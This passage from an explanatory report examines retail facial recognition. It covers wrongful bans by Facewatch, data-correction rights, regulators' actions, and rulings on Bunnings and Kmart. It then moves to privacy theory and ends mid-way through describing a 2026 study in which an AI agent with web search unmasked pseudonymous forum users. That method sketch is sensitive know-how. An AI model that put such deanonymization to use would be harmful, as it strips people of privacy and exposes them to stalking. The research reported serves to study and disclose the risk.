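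"Human error" also covers different failures that need different remedies. In several cases the alert was apparently right but staff approached the wrong customer. The Independent's *Sainsbury's slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender* reports that Sainsbury's gave this explanation after staff removed Warren Rajah from its Elephant and Castle shop and confiscated his shopping. It gave the same explanation in Matt Arnold's case. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) adds that Arnold had already scanned a loyalty card, so staff could easily have found out who he was. In the newest case, Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reported in November that Sainsbury's escorted Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, out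 of a Bromley supermarket and banned her nationwide after staff confused her with someone Facewatch had flagged.

Sainsbury's said that trained managers review every match and that it gave extra training after Rajah's case. Arnold's removal came later, so the training was not enough. A careful review of the alert doesn't help if the manager then loses track of which customer it was about. Staff need to compare the alert picture with the customer immediately before speaking to them.

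Another failure is a false entry, where the software and the guard identify the right person but the accusation is untrue. This happened to Long, to the woman accused over the paracetamol and apparently to Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old from Chester whom Home Bargains told to leave. *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the shop had linked him to a theft he had nothing to do with. "I thought I was going to be sick," Clayton said. All three needed Facewatch to delete the entry for every shop that could receive it and to find out how it passed review.

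The third possibility is a false match, and the remedy is a higher match threshold or a better stored picture. The shopper has no entry of their own to delete, and can set off the same alert on any visit while the other person's picture stays on the list.

In two of the 2026 cases, the public accounts don't make clear whether the picture on file was of the shopper, with a false accusation attached, or of a thief who looked like her. Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026) describes a manager telling a woman to leave because of a record that she had stolen shoes a year earlier. A Budgens shop told Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer, to leave, according to Big Brother Watch's *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* (2026). Facewatch could settle the question by looking at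 the entry, but the shopper has to make a formal request first.

### Getting an entry corrected

According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition support*, the person sends a subject access request, a demand for a copy of one's own data, to both the shop and Facewatch, with proof of identity. The companies have one month to reply and must correct mistakes. The campaign group objects that people have to hand over even more personal data to learn what they are accused of. But Facewatch probably needs some identity check, since it should not send details of a person's alleged crimes to anyone who asks.

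While a dispute continues, a listed person can ask Facewatch to stop using the entry, because data protection law gives people a right to restrict the use of data whose accuracy they contest. Since June 2026 every British organization must also offer a clear way to make data protection complaints, acknowledge each one within 30 days, investigate it and report the outcome. The ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of businesses that had heard of the act behind the change did not know this duty applied to them or thought it did not.

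None of this helped Rajah much. Retail Gazette reported that Facewatch told him it had no incidents or alerts associated with him and had played no part in staff approaching him, and that it referred him to Sainsbury's, which offered him a £75 voucher. Long was offered a £25 voucher, which he rejected as an insult. The right to correct a false entry doesn't help someone whom staff mistook for another person, because their complaint is about how the shop behaved.

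People also have rights over significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, including a right to contest the outcome. Facewatch says these rights do not apply to its system because a person checks each alert before acting. That is a reasonable answer for face matching, but a weaker one for the exclusion itself, because the employee in the second shop never sees the evidence and so cannot weigh it.

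### What the regulator has done

If the companies refuse to correct a mistake, the person can complain to the ICO. In February 2022 the ICO told Facewatch that it was breaching rules on lawful processing, storage periods, biometric data, criminal records and the protection of children, among others. It also said Facewatch had failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against people's rights. The investigation was already under way when Big Brother Watch filed a complaint about Facewatch and the Southern Co-op supermarket chain in July 2022, though the group presents the findings as a vindication.

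Facewatch promised changes, and in March 2023 the ICO (2023) closed the case without a penalty. The published copy of the ICO's letter blacks out these changes, so outsiders cannot check whether the company made them. Facewatch then advertised that the "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch". Big Brother Watch (2023) reports that the ICO publicly denied giving blanket approval and asked the company to remove the ICO logo from the advertising.

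In its letter, the ICO warned that it would revisit the matter if it received reports of further incidents. In February 2026, more than nine months after the shop barred Long, the ICO confirmed to him that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. Somebody made a freedom of information request for the past year's correspondence with Facewatch, and in April the regulator refused to confirm or deny that it held any, according to the ICO's *IC-493213-P6T4* (2026). In Bovens's terms, the ICO is a forum that can question Facewatch, judge it and impose consequences. In 2023 it questioned and judged Facewatch but gave advice instead of imposing consequences.

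### A list of lawyers

In 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs the New York arena and Radio City Music Hall, used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it, including those who had no part in the lawsuits. That November, security staff at Radio City stopped Kelly Conlon, a New Jersey lawyer who was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show. Conlon's firm was in a dispute with a restaurant company in the same group, but she did not work on the case.

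The match was correct, and Conlon did work for the firm. The company said it had notified the firm in advance, which is more warning than a British shopper gets from Facewatch. The objection was to the reason for the ban. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the company in January 2023 that the policy might break civil rights law and could discourage lawyers from taking on legitimate cases, such as claims of sexual harassment.

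The lawyers won little in court. A state judge ordered the company to admit them under a 1941 law that stops theatres and concert halls from turning away people with valid tickets. The law does not cover sporting events, so the company could still keep them out of basketball games. An appeals court lifted the order in March 2023 because the law provides for payment of money, not an injunction. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a separate claim under a New York City law that forbids businesses to profit from sharing biometric data, ruling that keeping lawyers out was not profiting in the law's sense. The fairness of using a face list against opponents in court remained largely untested.

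In Britain, Facewatch's own rules limit its list to people suspected of unlawful acts, and data protection law would make a list of opposing lawyers very hard to justify.

### The freedom to ban people

Shopkeepers could ban people long before they had software to help, and English law gives them wide freedom to do so. A shop can ask a customer to leave without giving a reason, provided it does not discriminate on grounds such as race or disability, and anyone who stays becomes a trespasser.

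The ICO's *Using personal information to protect your business from crime* gives the example of a small shop, run by a woman called Ruth, where a customer becomes violent towards a cashier. Ruth puts up a notice with one picture and a short description behind the counter, where only staff can see it. She sets a date to review it, perhaps three months away, and tells her staff not to share the information outside the business.

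Ruth knows the evidence because the incident happened in her shop. A customer who thinks she is wrong can argue with her or go to the shop next door. With a shared list, the shop next door may turn the same customer away without knowing what happened. Ruth's cashiers will also forget faces and eventually leave, whereas a camera checks every visitor until the entry expires. These differences make a mistake more harmful and harder to challenge, even if each shop is only using its old freedom to turn people away.

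Retailers could reply that thieves also steal from nearby shops, and that a shared list is meant to warn those shops. ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) cites the industry's estimate of almost 5.5 million thefts and 43,000 violent incidents against staff a year. A cashier has a strong interest in knowing that a customer punched a worker at a nearby shop. This is a good reason to share entries about violence, but a much weaker one for sharing an alleged theft of paracetamol.

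Sainsbury's also says that 90% of the people the system identifies do not come back. Some of them may have stopped stealing, but others may be stealing elsewhere, and innocent people stay away too. Long has not returned to the B&M that barred him, and someone like him at Sainsbury's would count towards the 90%.

A public body has to justify a ban more fully than a shop does. If a council bars a resident from its libraries, the resident can ask a court to review the decision, and the court will generally expect the council to have explained the accusation and listened to the resident's answer. Fairness often requires public bodies to give reasons, though English law has no general rule that they must.

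Football has the closest parallel to a shared list. A club can ban a supporter from its own ground, much as Ruth can ban a customer, but only a court can ban a supporter from every professional ground in the country, by making a football banning order. The court hears evidence, and the order lasts between three and ten years. The supporter can appeal and can later ask for the order to end early. The law thus treats a ban across many premises as more serious than a ban from one.

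A court hearing for every suspected shoplifter would be impractical. Shops also usually have a picture of the suspect but no name or address, so they cannot write to the person beforehand. But an employee who turns someone away could hand them a card giving the alleged offence, its date, the shop that reported it and an address for disputing it. With such a card, Long could have pointed straight to the footage of 9 April.

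## When a venue may scan faces: notice, consent and proportionality

To find the few people on its watchlist, a venue has to scan everyone who walks in. In the Foodstuffs trial, that meant about 187,000 scans for each match that staff confirmed. The right to correct a watchlist entry does not help the other shoppers, who have no entry. Their protection, if they have any, is the law on whether the venue may scan faces at all. That law varies so much that a shop could lawfully scan faces in New York City and incur daily fines for doing the same in Buffalo.

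### Who gets to decide

Notice means telling people, at or before the moment of collection, that a venue is collecting their data and why. If a law requires only notice, it is up to visitors to read the sign and leave if they don't want to be scanned. New York City's law on face scanning in shops works this way.

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for businesses from Australia's national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), lists four elements of valid consent. The person must be adequately informed, the consent must be voluntary, it must be current and specific, and the person must have the capacity to understand and communicate the choice. A law that requires consent lets each visitor refuse to be scanned. The best-known example is in Illinois and is covered in *Who should answer for harm: users, venues, makers and platforms*. Australian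 and European law also start from consent, but their exceptions matter more in practice than the rule.

Proportionality is the legal test of whether an intrusion is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. A regulator or court makes the final decision. If the cameras pass the test, the venue may scan people who object to them.

Consent works poorly for face scanning at an entrance open to the public. The software has to process a face before it can tell whose it is, so it cannot skip people who have refused. The shoplifters a venue is looking for would all refuse, and if the venue offered objectors a separate entrance without cameras, the shoplifters would use it.

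Walking past a sign is weak evidence of consent to face scanning, because the shopper may not have read it or may have no other shop nearby. The OAIC guide advises that signs alone will generally not establish consent to face recognition, and that consent is most likely to work where a venue deals with people before they arrive, through bookings or memberships. A shop that wants to scan everyone therefore usually needs an exception to the consent requirement. The most closely argued case so far, concerning the Australian hardware chain Bunnings, was mainly about how wide that exception should be.

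### The Bunnings system

For three years from November 2018, Bunnings ran face recognition in 63 of its stores in New South Wales and Victoria (62 by the regulator's latest count). Software compared everyone who came in with a watchlist of repeat offenders, organised criminals and others Bunnings considered a threat, and alerted a small group of staff to any match. If there was no match, the system deleted the customer's data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, a commentary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons.

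Australia's Privacy Act classes biometric data as sensitive. A company may collect it only if the collection is reasonably necessary for its work and the person consents, unless an exception applies. Both sides agreed that Bunnings could not practicably ask every customer for consent, so it relied on two exceptions. One covers serious threats to life, health or safety. The case mainly concerned the other, which applies when a company has reason to suspect unlawful activity connected with its business and reasonably believes that collecting the data is necessary to take appropriate action.

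Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind found against Bunnings in October 2024 and published the determination that November. Kind accepted that the company meant well, but called face recognition "the most intrusive option" in OAIC's *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool*. Kind argued in a blog post, *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, that software looking for repeat offenders dealt with only a small portion of the security threats in the stores, that a mask or balaclava could defeat it, and that it could match the wrong person. For those limited benefits, Bunnings had probably collected the faces of hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge.

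Under the main orders in the OAIC's *Bunnings determination*, Bunnings must not repeat the practice, must publish a statement about it, and must destroy the data it still holds after a year.

### Where the tribunal parted from the Commissioner

Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered the case afresh and ruled on 4 February 2026 (ARTA 130 of 2026). The regulator's guide and a law firm commentary, Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*, both give that date, and MLex reported the ruling the same day in *Bunnings' use of facial recognition not unlawful, Australian tribunal rules* (2026). A later OAIC news release dates the ruling to March, possibly confusing it with the Commissioner's statement about it, which Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on administrative tribunal's decision on Bunnings's use* dates to 5 March.

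The tribunal rejected Bunnings's argument that it had collected nothing from customers who did not match because their data stayed in a server's working memory for only a few thousandths of a second. The Privacy Act sets no minimum time for a collection, and it was enough that Bunnings had captured the faces in order to match them. The tribunal also rejected the argument that the camera images were "samples" and only the templates made from them were biometric data. If either argument had succeeded, almost any shop could have scanned its customers without the Privacy Act applying to most of them.

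The tribunal then asked the same three questions Kind had asked about whether Bunnings could reasonably believe the system was necessary, and disagreed with Kind's answer to each.

Kind had judged the system's suitability against all crime in Bunnings stores, including crime by first-time offenders, whom a watchlist cannot catch. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower description of the problem as repeat offending by people the company already knew about. Known offenders were a fairly small share of all offenders, but an alert let staff remove them before anything happened, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting people after a theft or threat. Staff also felt safer. People checked each match, and the tribunal found that this adequately addressed the risk of acting on a false one.

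The alternatives to face scanning included better CCTV, more guards, staff training, closer work with the police and court orders to keep known offenders out. Security experts told the tribunal that none of them would reliably pick out repeat offenders in a Bunnings store. The stores are large, have several entrances and let customers drive in. Their shelves also hold axes, drills and screwdrivers that an angry customer could use as weapons.

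Bunnings had records of organised theft and of staff in a store facing threats or abuse at least every two to three days. Its system deleted unmatched faces almost at once, nobody could rebuild a face from a template, and hackers were unlikely to get the data and Bunnings was unlikely to sell it. The tribunal still called the scanning a significant intrusion, but considered that these features limited the intrusion enough for the scanning to be proportionate.

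Most of the disagreement comes from how the problem is described. If the aim is to reduce crime in the store, guards and good lighting are real alternatives to face recognition and may do more. But if the aim is to spot known offenders as they arrive, almost nothing else will work, so describing the problem this way rules out most alternatives from the start. A company will naturally prefer the narrower description. Bunnings had a good reason to, since the repeat offenders were the ones it had records of and a small number of people can do a lot of the harm. The Australian Retail Council, an industry body, attributes 60% of retail crime incidents to 10% of offenders, according to Kelly (2026), in *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail*.

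The tribunal also applied a more lenient standard than the regulator. It had to decide only whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds to believe face recognition was necessary, not whether it actually was. Squire Patton Boggs observes that the regulator had treated "reasonable belief" almost as a requirement for proof, focusing on outliers such as balaclavas. Under the tribunal's approach, two sensible companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and both be within the law.

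So the ruling is weaker evidence about whether the cameras were worthwhile than it may seem. According to KWM, the tribunal was impressed that the system produced a significant number of matches and alerts. But the number of alerts doesn't show how much harm they prevented, which the evaluator of the Foodstuffs trial tried to measure with its 16% estimate. Fast deletion also answers only part of Kind's objection. Storing faces for four milliseconds leaves a hacker little to steal, but the software still compares every customer with a list of suspected criminals, and a false match harms the customer however quickly the system deletes the other faces.

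### What Bunnings still got wrong

The tribunal ruled against Bunnings on notice. One of the company's entrance signs said that the cameras "may include facial recognition", and a privacy poster in the stores did not mention the technology. The tribunal held that customers could not tell from this that the company was collecting sensitive data about them. Bunnings had argued that naming the technology in its privacy policy would tip off offenders. The tribunal answered that warning people in advance can deter them. This is surely right for a shop that wants to keep thieves away, but less so for one that wants to catch them.

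The tribunal also ruled against Bunnings on risk assessment. The company had trained staff, restricted access to the system and consulted lawyers, but the tribunal found these steps piecemeal. Bunnings had not made a formal, structured and documented assessment of the privacy risks before switching the cameras on.

The exception let Bunnings scan faces without consent, but the law still required it to tell people it was doing so.

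The Commissioner did not appeal. In a statement, the OAIC told retailers to treat the ruling as a useful case study "rather than a green light". But Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, warned that the technology could spread widely through shops and other privately owned spaces. The tribunal has designated the ruling as a guidance decision, so most of its members must take it into account in similar cases.

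Bunnings plans to switch its facial recognition cameras back on from early 2027, starting in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. Daffey's *Tom Elliott questions how Bunnings will enforce facial recognition rollout* (1 December 2026) reports that the company will tell customers about the scanning as they enter. The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths have been running their own trials, according to Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026). They will find the Bunnings reasoning harder to use because, although supermarkets also sell knives, customers do not drive into them.

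### The 2026 guidance

In July 2026 the OAIC rewrote its guide to fit the ruling. A company must be able to say what the threat is, why it is serious, and why other measures would not work in that building. A chain can assess several stores together only if they are substantially similar, and it should record why it thinks so. Scanning everyone would not be a proportionate way to deal with less serious conduct that involves no violence or pattern of repeat offending. The OAIC also suggests using cameras in only part of a store, which Bunnings does not seem to have tried.

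The guide requires more notice than the old store posters gave. A sign must specifically state that face recognition is in use and why, and the duty to notify covers everyone the camera captures, including people who do not match. From 10 December 2026, a privacy policy must also disclose when the company uses a computer program to make, or help make, decisions that significantly affect people. Refusing someone entry to a shop that sells essential goods could be such a decision.

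In the guide, the regulator maintains that an alternative need not be equally effective to count, and cites the tribunal's ruling for this. But in the passage it cites, the tribunal dismissed the alternatives because they "could not achieve the same outcome" in dealing with repeat offenders. If an alternative must achieve the same outcome, the test is close to one of equal effectiveness.

Australian law can also require face recognition. In South Australia, a venue licensed for more than 30 gaming machines must use it to keep out people it has barred from gambling. The venue does not need consent because a statute expressly authorises the scanning. A general duty to exclude barred gamblers would not remove the need for consent.

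### Kmart

The discount chain Kmart, which has the same parent company as Bunnings, used face recognition against refund fraud, where someone asks for money back on goods they never bought. It started in one store in June 2020, added 27 more by December 2021, and stopped in July 2022, four days after the regulator opened an investigation.

Kmart's cameras captured each customer at the entrance and again at the returns counter. If a refund request looked suspicious, staff could call up footage of that customer arriving, presumably to see whether they had the item with them. Because any customer might later ask for a refund, Kmart had to keep the faces of everyone who came in. *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025) redacts how long it kept them, but a system that works this way cannot delete faces after a few milliseconds. Kmart's 28 stores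 also shared a watchlist of suspected fraudsters.

Kind found the system only partly suitable because it could help with only some kinds of refund fraud. The amount it saved was small compared with Kmart's estimate of the fraud and tiny compared with the chain's A$9.2 billion revenue in the 2020 financial year.

Kmart also had alternatives that seem simple. It could have moved the returns counter to the entrance, so that nobody could take something off a shelf and then return it. It could have put electronic tags on goods or asked for receipts. At the time it usually accepted change-of-mind returns without proof of purchase, a practice it ended in August 2024. A Kmart manager reported that more customers had since become aggressive. Kind took this seriously but pointed out that refusing a refund can anger people however the shop detects the fraud.

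Kmart had not compared any of these options before installing the cameras, although its internal standards required it to. Kind concluded that Kmart could not reasonably have thought it proportionate to collect the faces of many thousands of innocent people for such a limited benefit.

Kmart also tried to describe its aim narrowly, saying the "appropriate action" it wanted to take included finding out whether a customer was on its watchlist. Kind called this circular because, if the method is part of the aim, the data the method needs will always be necessary. The tribunal has not yet dealt with that objection in a refund case, and it will hear Kmart's appeal in early 2027.

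The Bunnings ruling's lenient standard for a reasonable belief should help Kmart, as should the tribunal's willingness to accept a company's own account of its problem. But Kmart's case looks weaker than Bunnings's, since Kmart kept everyone's facial data, could have moved a counter instead, and was mainly protecting money. Kmart will no doubt stress that some of its suspected fraudsters had been violent or threatening.

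Public opinion seems to follow a similar line. In the OAIC's survey, the share of Australians who see face recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. In polling that the retail council paid for, 81% supported using it to identify people who had threatened shop staff with a weapon. Kelly reports no figure for refund fraud. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think the technology is dangerous and still want it used against armed offenders.

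Australia may replace these tests with a requirement that any use of personal information be fair and reasonable. The government committed to this in 2023 but has not yet put it into effect, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The existing act exempts most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less, so an independent corner shop may be able to scan faces without passing any of the tests that Bunnings and Kmart faced.

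### New Zealand and Europe

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code makes the three questions a rule for almost everyone who uses biometrics. It took effect for new systems in November 2025 and gave organisations with existing systems until August 2026 to comply. An organisation must have reasonable grounds to believe that its system is effective, that no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably achieve the same purpose, and that the intrusion is proportionate, considering its effects on Māori. It must also adopt safeguards and tell people clearly what it is doing. If the benefit goes mainly to the business, it must substantially outweigh the privacy risk, so a shop needs a stronger case for scanning faces to protect stock than to protect staff.

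Australian law applies a similar test even when a company has its customers' consent, because the collection must still be reasonably necessary. But an Australian shop also needs either that consent or an exception, while a New Zealand shop that passes the test needs neither. In New Zealand, consent can count as a safeguard, but it cannot justify a system that is ineffective or excessive. The New Zealand approach is better suited to shops than a consent rule because it does not depend on pretending that customers have agreed.

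Squire Patton Boggs notes that the code also allows an organisation to run a limited trial before it has to show that its system is necessary. This makes sense because nobody can know whether cameras work in a shop before trying them there, but it is useful only if the trial's results are trustworthy. In the Foodstuffs trial, the comparison stores gradually stopped reporting. An even weaker trial could let a company scan thousands of people for months and learn very little.

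Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with some exceptions. One is explicit consent, but people must give it freely, and a shopper who has to accept a scan to buy food has little freedom to refuse. The other exception a shop might use is substantial public interest, which needs a basis in EU or national law, so the shop cannot decide for itself that it is serving the public.

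In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined Mercadona, the country's largest supermarket chain, about €2.5 million for using facial recognition in its stores. The cameras looked for people with criminal convictions whom a court had ordered to stay away, which is a much firmer basis than a shop employee's suspicion. The authority objected partly because the system scanned every customer, including children, and mainly served the company's private interests. In Britain, the broader ground of preventing unlawful acts lets shops use the Facewatch facial recognition system to look for people who have never been to court. The main rule is worded almost identically in both countries, but they differ in their exceptions and in how regulators apply them.

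The EU's newer AI Act bans real-time identification in public places only when it is done for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for abducted people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A supermarket scanning faces for its own purposes is outside this ban and stays under the GDPR. The act does class such systems as high-risk whoever uses them, which will bring duties on testing, documentation and human oversight.

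Private use may be harder to distinguish from law enforcement if shops work closely with the police, because the AI Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the authorities. The act does not apply in Britain, where Facewatch operates, but Facewatch's planned police alerts would raise that question if a company set up the same service in France or Germany.

### A sign on the door

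New York City relies on notice. Since July 2021, any shop, restaurant or entertainment venue that collects customers' biometric data has had to put up a clear sign near every customer entrance. The business does not have to justify its cameras, or state on the sign what the data is for or how long it keeps it. The law also bans profiting from the data, but that did not help the lawyers whom Madison Square Garden kept out.

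A customer can sue for $500 over a missing sign, but must first give the business 30 days' written warning. If the business puts up the sign in that time, the claim ends. A business that ignores the law therefore risks very little until somebody complains, and customers are unlikely to complain if they don't know the cameras are scanning their faces.

When a company does comply, the sign can have more effect than lawmakers might have expected. In January 2026 reporters noticed new signs at Wegmans supermarkets in the city telling customers that the company was collecting biometric data, with mentions of faces, eyes and voices. Wegmans then said it used face recognition in a small fraction of its stores, those with higher security risk, to identify people it had previously flagged for misconduct. It denied collecting eye scans or voice prints.

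So the sign was wrong, or at least much too broad, and shoppers learned the cameras' purpose from the press. Notice worked here because journalists asked questions and a well-known company felt it had to answer. Bovens's point that information released to the world at large has no particular forum applies to most signs, which get no press coverage. The city's law doesn't apply outside the city, so it gave Wegmans no reason to put up signs in its other stores.

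### Bans

In 2026, Erie County in western New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from using face recognition on the public, with fines of up to $5,000 a day. A violation lasting 30 days could lead to $150,000 in fines there but no penalty in New York City.

The act exempts government bodies and banks. American privacy laws often exempt banks, usually on the argument that federal rules already govern how banks handle customers' data, though those rules were not written to cover cameras in bank lobbies. Because government bodies are exempt, the police in Erie County may scan a street where shops may not. This is the reverse of the British position that Page criticises, in which shops have wider grounds for scanning than the police.

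Since 2021, Portland, Oregon, has prohibited private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, and people can sue for $1,000 for each day of a violation. Bills before the New York City Council would replace the city's sign requirement with a ban. One would stop shops, arenas and other public venues from using biometric technology to identify customers, and another would stop landlords from using it on tenants.

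The best argument for a ban is that people can understand and enforce it. An inspector who finds a working system has found a violation, and does not need to examine the system's threshold and deletion speed or the venue's crime records. The Bunnings case was finally decided more than four years after the company switched its cameras off. Few regulators can handle many cases like that, and few small shops could produce the evidence Bunnings did.

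A ban on face recognition takes a safeguard away from people such as the Bunnings staff who faced regular threats. A legislature that passes one is assuming that guards, panic buttons and police can protect them nearly as well, or that the harm face recognition does to everyone else outweighs the difference. It also gives up the chance to test that assumption, because no local shop can run a trial. A badly drafted ban could prohibit face scans even at a gym that lets members use a card instead, an arrangement that raises few of the same objections.

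### Four venues under the four approaches

The table applies each approach to four venues. The first two resemble cases in this section, and the other two resemble the disputes over Madison Square Garden and the building in Spokane. No court has ruled on these exact facts, so the entries are predictions.

| Venue | Notice (New York City) | Consent with exceptions (EU) | Proportionality (Australia, New Zealand) | Ban (Erie County) |
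|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware store with violent repeat offenders | Lawful with a sign | Only if national law provides a ground | Probably lawful, with clear notice, a risk assessment and fast deletion | Unlawful |
| Grocery deterring petty theft | Lawful with a sign | Only if national law provides a ground, which is less likely | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| Stadium barring critics | Scanning lawful with a sign | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
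| Landlord logging tenants | Sign law does not apply, but tenants must consent under a separate law | Only if tenants can freely choose a key instead | Hard to justify in either country, and in Australia tenants must also consent | Depends on whether the ban covers housing |

The stadium example is the strongest evidence against relying on notice alone. A sign tells critics that the cameras are there, but the stadium can still use the cameras to keep them out. Unlike a shop, a stadium sells tickets in advance and could include consent to face scanning in the terms. This would probably fail the Australian test, because fans who must agree or miss the match have not agreed voluntarily, and keeping out critics is not reasonably necessary for running a stadium.

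Grocery stores are the hardest venue to classify, because few would use face scanning only to deter petty theft. Foodstuffs limited its watchlists to seriously harmful behaviour, and the New Zealand regulator accepted the trial on that basis, but later figures also show a fall in shoplifting. Once a shop has cameras, it will be tempted to add ordinary thieves to its watchlist, and the proportionality judgment for violent offenders does not cover them. Regulators would have to check the watchlist periodically, as well as the assessment the company wrote before it started scanning.

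Unlike a shop, a landlord can practicably get consent, because the landlord knows the tenants and can ask them. New York City has required this consent since 2021 in buildings with electronic entry systems. Landlords must generally delete entry records within 90 days and may not use them to harass or evict anyone. But tenants depend on the landlord for their home and may not feel able to refuse. The OAIC suggests asking whether a person who refuses gets an alternative without any detriment. Landlords can easily provide one, since a key opens the door without recording a face.

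## Identifying strangers at low cost

A shop that uses face recognition compares faces with a list it made itself, and customers who object at least know whose cameras they are. Someone who photographs a stranger on a train has no such list, but can search for the stranger's name using services that have collected billions of pictures from the open web. Language models can do something similar with writing, by linking a person's pseudonymous posts to those under their real name. Most of this information was already public, but finding and connecting it now takes less time, money and skill.

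### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection people have when information about them exists but is hard to find and connect. The phrase became a legal term through an American freedom-of-information case. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the "rap sheet" of Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had linked to organised crime. The FBI held these records of arrests, charges and convictions on more than 24 million people. The journalists asked only for matters of public record, which anyone could in principle look up in court files. An appeals court agreed with them that Medico's privacy interest in such facts was minimal at best.

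The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court found a "vast difference" between records that could be found by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. The Court reasoned that if the facts had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for them. It also noted that 47 states restricted access to their own criminal history summaries, although the individual events were on the public record.

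The ruling interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so it limits what federal agencies release but does not stop a private company from compiling the same records. The U.S. Department of Justice told agencies to treat all requesters alike, on the principle that disclosure to one is disclosure to all (*Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision*, 1989). A reporter looking into defence contracts therefore has no better claim to a rap sheet than a stalker does. Journalists have resented the decision ever since. According to *One opinion spoils spirit of federal access law* (Cameron and Daugherty, 2001), agencies spent the next twelve years using it to curtail press access, with the courts' approval.

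The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger turned the phrase into a general theory. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), they argue that information that is hard to obtain or understand is to some degree safe. Online information is easy to discover when a search engine can find it, anyone can open it, it identifies the person it concerns, and an outsider can make sense of it. It becomes more obscure if any of these four conditions is missing. A holiday photograph on a public website with no name attached lacks only identification, which a face search engine supplies.

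The theory depends on the claim that effort deters people, so only those who want hard-to-get information badly enough will go after it. Obscurity therefore makes information less likely to be found, but doesn't guarantee protection against a determined person. It also covers facts that aren't secret. Hartzog and Selinger cite a New York court that ruled against a county's online "Wall of Shame", which showed the names and mugshots of people arrested for drunk driving. The arrests were public record, but the court objected to the "limitless and eternal notoriety" of publishing them on the internet. In *Why You Can No Longer Get Lost in the Crowd* (2019), Hartzog and Selinger argue that lawmakers are wrong to assume a clear line between public and private, because people share much of everyday life with some people but not with everyone.

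Their 2015 article is about governments, and the friction they want to keep includes warrants as well as encryption. The law restrains the police, but effort and expense were the main restraints on private watchers. Making surveillance easier and cheaper therefore removes more of the protection against an ex-partner or a curious colleague than against a police detective.

### Contextual integrity

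Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, bases her account of privacy on social norms instead of cost. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) holds that gathering and sharing information should be appropriate to the setting and follow that setting's norms of distribution. Nissenbaum (2007) gives the rules of confidentiality in law and medicine as examples of such norms. Judging a flow of information means asking who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. If a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem in confidence and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information has gone to the wrong recipient on the wrong terms.

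The two theories often agree, but they differ when a difficult search is improper or an easy one is acceptable. On Nissenbaum's view, a private detective who spends a month getting hold of someone's medical records has still broken the norms of medicine, while a customer who looks up a plumber's licence in seconds has broken none. Obscurity is about how likely somebody is to find something out, so it is the better guide to what changes when tools make searching easier. It is much less useful for judging whether the search was appropriate.

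New technology also poses a problem for contextual integrity because it can change the norms. If enough people search the faces of strangers they meet, that could become the norm, and a theory that only enforced existing norms would give no grounds for objecting. A defender can reply that a norm has to serve the purposes of its setting, and that people would stop speaking openly in a support group if any visitor could identify them. That reply seems right, but it moves the argument from what the norms are to what they should be.

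### Unmasking accounts with language models

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person. Researchers have long known that very little information can identify someone. In an often-cited calculation, postcode, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87% of the US population, and a later study linked supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. These methods needed structured data, such as tables of ratings. A forum user's comments about work, children and a bad knee could reveal who they were only if a skilled investigator read through them.

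In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, showed that language models can now do the reading needed to deanonymize people online. They withheld their code and exact prompts to prevent misuse and did not try to unmask any truly pseudonymous accounts on the forums they studied.

Their first experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who each person was. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts and asked it to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct, and it gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between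 $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each correct name. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25% to 52% of people, and 72% to 90% of its answers were correct.

An agent searching the web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. The team therefore built a second system with four stages and ran it on fixed collections of profiles:

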